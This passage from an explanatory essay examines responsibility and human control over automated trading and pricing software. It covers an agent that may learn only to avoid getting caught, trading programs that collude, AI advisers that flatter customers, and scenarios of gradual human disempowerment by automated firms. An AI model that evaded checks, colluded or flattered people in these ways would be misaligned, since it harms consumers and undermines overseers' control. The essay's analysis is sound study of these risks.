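Hall is more worried about software than his description of markets might suggest. Most of his speech concerns what he calls deep trading agents, neural networks that choose and carry out trades by themselves. Nobody can tell why such a network made a trade by reading its millions of internal numbers. He recalls an image-recognition network that correctly labeled a photograph of a panda, then labeled it a gibbon with high confidence after researchers altered the image too slightly for a person to notice. A trading network might likewise switch from "buy" to "strong sell" after a tiny price change, and a person watching would struggle to tell whether it had made an error or found a real pattern.

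Managers can use simplified explanations of what a network does, but one explanation may fit many networks that behave differently in unusual conditions. Hall argues that this does not excuse a manager who installs a very complex program, because the manager chose it over a simpler one and is therefore responsible for any harm caused by the difference between them. In Hall's view, managers have the same responsibility for a trading desk staffed by people.

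Hall therefore argues that firms should test a trading agent alongside other agents in a simulated market, set losses at which it must stop, and give a person a kill switch. They should also train it on the regulator's rules, then check whether it follows them or has only learned not to get caught. He considers it safer to have neural networks look for trading signals and simpler programs act on them. Hall understood that some firms were already doing this in 2024.

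Hall doesn't claim that responsible managers alone would make the market safe. He worries that trading programs could become too alike or learn to collude, and a manager who sees only one firm's program would have trouble noticing either problem. He assigns the job of watching for both to his own committee, which can stress-test the whole system.

### People who set the rules of interaction

A third group of people runs the systems that competing firms share. When RealPage changed its sold-out mode or Google adjusted its ad auctions, a few employees changed how everyone's software interacted without any client having to change its goal. The exchange that programmed a five-second pause into futures trading did more to stop the flash crash than any trader did. Hall suggests that trading venues could require every trading agent to incorporate the venue's rule book, which would also affect all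 traders at once.

On this account, control has moved to vendors, platforms and exchanges. This explains cases where somebody wanted prices to move in a particular direction, which happens often and which talk of unintended results leaves out. RealPage sold its software by promising higher revenue, and a court found that Google deliberately raised ad prices.

The account applies only where an operator sets the market's rules. The five online drug retailers that Brown and MacKay studied sell through their own websites, and no operator sets the rules by which they watch one another's prices. Operators can also face competition. Some ad exchanges reported losing revenue when they changed their auction format, and a stock exchange that slowed its fastest customers might lose them to another exchange. Competition would then constrain its staff much as it constrains the managers of the trading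 firms.

### Drift that no firm intends

The most pessimistic account holds that a system of competing automated firms can move away from what people want while every firm meets its goal. Critch (2021) argues this through a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In the story, companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software gradually takes over the managers' jobs, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, faster than governments can follow. Their products are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show in court that the companies harm consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only keep them content. In the end, the companies use up farmland, water and other things that people need to live.

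Critch tells the story several ways. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. Banks either automate to keep up or lose the companies' business. The ending is always the same, because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than one person's. Similarly, repairing or shutting down one company might achieve little, because its competitors would carry on. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, recommends looking more at the structure of the market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, than at individual firms' behavior.

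Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and government. In their scenario, machines become more competitive than people at almost everything, including work, decisions, art and companionship. Institutions that no longer need people then have less reason to serve them. A government that collects little tax from wages, for example, might pay less attention to wage earners. The scenario requires neither a sudden leap in AI's abilities nor a plan by AI systems to seize power.

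All this goes far beyond the evidence from pricing software. Charging $25 too much for rent does not bring people closer to running out of water. But in both the pricing cases and Critch's story, firms get what they asked for, and the combined result is one that nobody would have asked for.

### Two conditions for human control

Philosophers have tried to define when people control a machine that acts without them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a theory mainly for weapons that select their own targets, but they meant it to apply more widely. They first argue that having a person present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not control what the button does. A manager who accepts every recommended rent with one click has little more control over the rents.

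Their first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can check this by asking whether the system would have changed its behavior in the right way if those reasons or facts had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was detecting snow in the background and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

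Some pricing programs fail this condition even within one firm. In Baek and colleagues' model, demand estimates that looked accurate were wrong about the effect of a price cut. GPT-4's prices depended on wording that a manager could easily have thought irrelevant.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood the system well enough to answer for it. That person need not have been able to act at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it allows for the necessary maneuvers. If the pilot could not have discovered a fault, the engineers or inspectors who should have discovered it are responsible.

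Both conditions can hold for every firm in a market but fail for the market as a whole. In the earlier example, 1,000 investors have agents that all sell once the price is 5 percent below its peak, which turns a 6 percent fall into a 10 percent fall. Each agent does what its owner wants and would stop if the owner withdrew the order. Each owner understands the order and can answer for it. But nobody wants a 10 percent fall, and if one owner withdrew their order, the fall would be only 0.004 percentage points smaller. Nobody knows all 1,000 orders either, so the whole fall can't be traced to any one person.

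An admirer of Hayek could reply that the tin market also fails the second condition, since nobody understands all of it. That is true, but the tin market comes close to meeting the first, because the price changes when a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin. Perhaps a market needs to respond to people's reasons but doesn't need anyone who can answer for the result.

It would then matter *whose* reasons the price responds to, a question Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open. They require only that the reasons be human, and accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. A cartel's price easily meets both of their conditions for such control, because it follows the members' wishes and the members know what they have done. Buyers who complain about high prices may therefore want something other than more human control.

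### Changing a goal alone

Firms' freedom to change their software means little if using it would put them out of business. In the two-firm market, a firm could use that freedom and survive. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and one manager decides to charge the competitive price for the customers' sake. If the rival matches the price, the firm loses a third of its profit, but its rival loses just as much, so the firm does not fall behind. Its owners may object, but no competitor will drive it out of business.

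A firm that gives up speed or cheap automation falls behind rivals that keep them. Hall remembers racing other traders to respond first to new American employment figures. Programs were faster, and he says no sensible person now expects to make money that way. Investors put their capital where it earns most, so people who compete directly with better software run out of money to trade with.

How quickly this happens depends on what human supervision costs. Suppose two investment firms start with equal capital. One lets its software run unsupervised and grows by 10 percent a year. The other pays people to check the software and grows by 8 percent. After 20 years, the careful firm has 41 percent of their combined capital, but after 100 years it has only 14 percent. If the checks reduce growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the careful firm has 48 percent even after 100 years. Its share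 would fall faster if investors moved their money to the faster-growing firm.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) asks how strong the pressure to compete would be compared with leaders' interest in not losing control. He finds Kulveit and colleagues' discussion too abstract to answer this. Critch's story also gives no figure for how far a company that keeps its managers would fall behind.

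One reader of Critch's story objected that software which truly served a company's shareholders would warn them of what was coming. Critch replied with a more detailed account of how a board might lose control. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the software's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to manage without them, even if it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would keep holding these meetings, but none will do so alone.

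The boards could agree to slow down together, which is the kind of solution Critch favors. But antitrust law is aimed at agreements among competitors to limit how they compete. A government rule requiring the meetings would avoid that problem, at least for the companies it covers.

### Responsibility without the power to steer

Hall holds managers responsible for programs whose behavior they may be unable to predict. This can be consistent with holding people responsible only for what they could have prevented. The manager could not control the program at the time but chose to install it, just as a drunk driver chose to drink. The comparison depends on the manager having known about the danger. A German fuel station manager in 2017 probably had little idea that the software might weaken competition. A manager who buys such software now has less of an excuse, because the research is public.

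The comparison also assumes that one person's choice made the difference. The accident would not have happened if the driver had stayed sober, but the market would have fallen almost as far if one of the 1,000 investors had stayed out of it. Each investor can be responsible for its own sale without being responsible for the crash.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an old philosophical puzzle in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. On one reading, the captain is responsible for the death, not Jim, because the captain created the choice. A vendor or exchange whose rules leave its clients only bad options would be responsible in a similar way. But most clients have more freedom than Jim. For example, a landlord who dislikes RealPage's rent recommendations can cancel the contract.

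Courts sometimes hold people liable for harm they could not control. The two philosophers note that some kinds of civil liability require only a causal link between a person and the harm, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge and intention. They warn that blame without real control may be unfair and hard to enforce. But a firm that expects to pay for whatever its program does still has a reason to test the program first, which may be the most useful effect of Hall's rule.

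Testing has to be realistic, though. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs mostly stopped colluding when they met unfamiliar partners, but they resumed once the new pairs had learned. A short test would have shown something close to competition, so even a manager who checked the software conscientiously would have been wrong about what it would do.

### What competition rewards

Some people expect competition to correct bad software, because a firm whose program makes poor decisions loses money and replaces the program. Competition probably disciplines software more strictly than it does people, because a firm can replace a program without dismissing anyone.

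But competition discourages only behavior that hurts the firm itself. It should eventually remove errors like those in Baek and colleagues' model, because a firm gains by correcting them. The fast software in Brown and MacKay's example survives competition because it raises the profits of both the firm that uses it and its slower rival.

Competition may even reward software for causing harm. Hall imagines a trading program named Flo that analyzes other traders' behavior instead of what assets are worth. Because Flo profits from sudden market swings, it might learn to make them larger. Human traders have the same incentive, but rules against market abuse restrain them. Hall thinks managers could train Flo to follow those rules too, though he says he is only cautiously optimistic.

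Hall also fears that competition will make traders too similar. No person can take in all the available information, so human traders notice different things and react differently to a shock. If firms agree on which model is best and that model can read everything, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one. He admits that this is an intuition and that new AI models may make markets more varied at first.

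His own example of the danger involves human traders. When he started trading in the mid-1990s, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was thriving, and banks and other funds were hiring mathematicians to find similar profits. Long-Term Capital Management almost collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Human traders can also become dangerously alike, and whether software makes this more likely depends on how many different models firms end up using.

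### Replies to the drift argument

Davidson's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that their argument that everyone loses power is convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what their owners want. Otherwise, Davidson argues, the process ends with a few people holding most of the power. If machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the owners of the machines still receive an income, which they can have AI systems invest for them.

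Davidson also thinks that leaders could stop the process, because only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and governments. Truthful AI advisers would help them see the danger, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, they could cooperate to avoid it. The slow pace would give everyone time to respond. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He presents all this as rough notes after a couple of days' reading, so the figure is not a careful estimate.

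The pricing evidence mostly fits the claim about concentration. When rents or ad prices rose, landlords and Google gained, even if nobody chose the exact price. In Lee's experiment, however, the GPT-5 nano sellers' prices drifted so high that sellers and buyers both lost. The evidence on cooperation is less reassuring, because repeated dealings help rivals cooperate, and in the pricing experiments they cooperated against their customers.

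Defenders of the drift argument reply that owning something on paper need not bring real power over it. They point to Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name. Kings once decided how to spend that money and now have almost no say. Critics answer that English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution rather than quietly. Shareholders may be a better example. They own the companies that use pricing software and receive the profits, but few could say how the software sets a price.

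Davidson also gives his own, stronger version of the argument. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI products, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who object to such products start fewer AI companies, so their influence shrinks. Competition gives customers what they ask for at each step, and their AI advisers don't warn them because customers have chosen advisers that won't.

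Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects instead that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out resistance, which could hold it back. People threatened by new machines have organized before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, with little lasting effect, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects AI to take several paths, some of which may reverse, rather than one long decline.

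The history of rent-pricing software supports this. Within about three years of ProPublica's investigation, tenants had sued, New York had passed a ban, and RealPage had agreed to change its programs. But the tenants sued only after journalists explained what the software did. Buyers who pay 1.60 for something that should cost 1.47 may never learn that they have a reason to protest.

Jedlička expects people whose jobs and profits depend on AI to organize too, with more money and political influence than the objectors, and he does not assume that the objectors will win. RealPage's lawsuit against New York's ban is a small example of such opposition.
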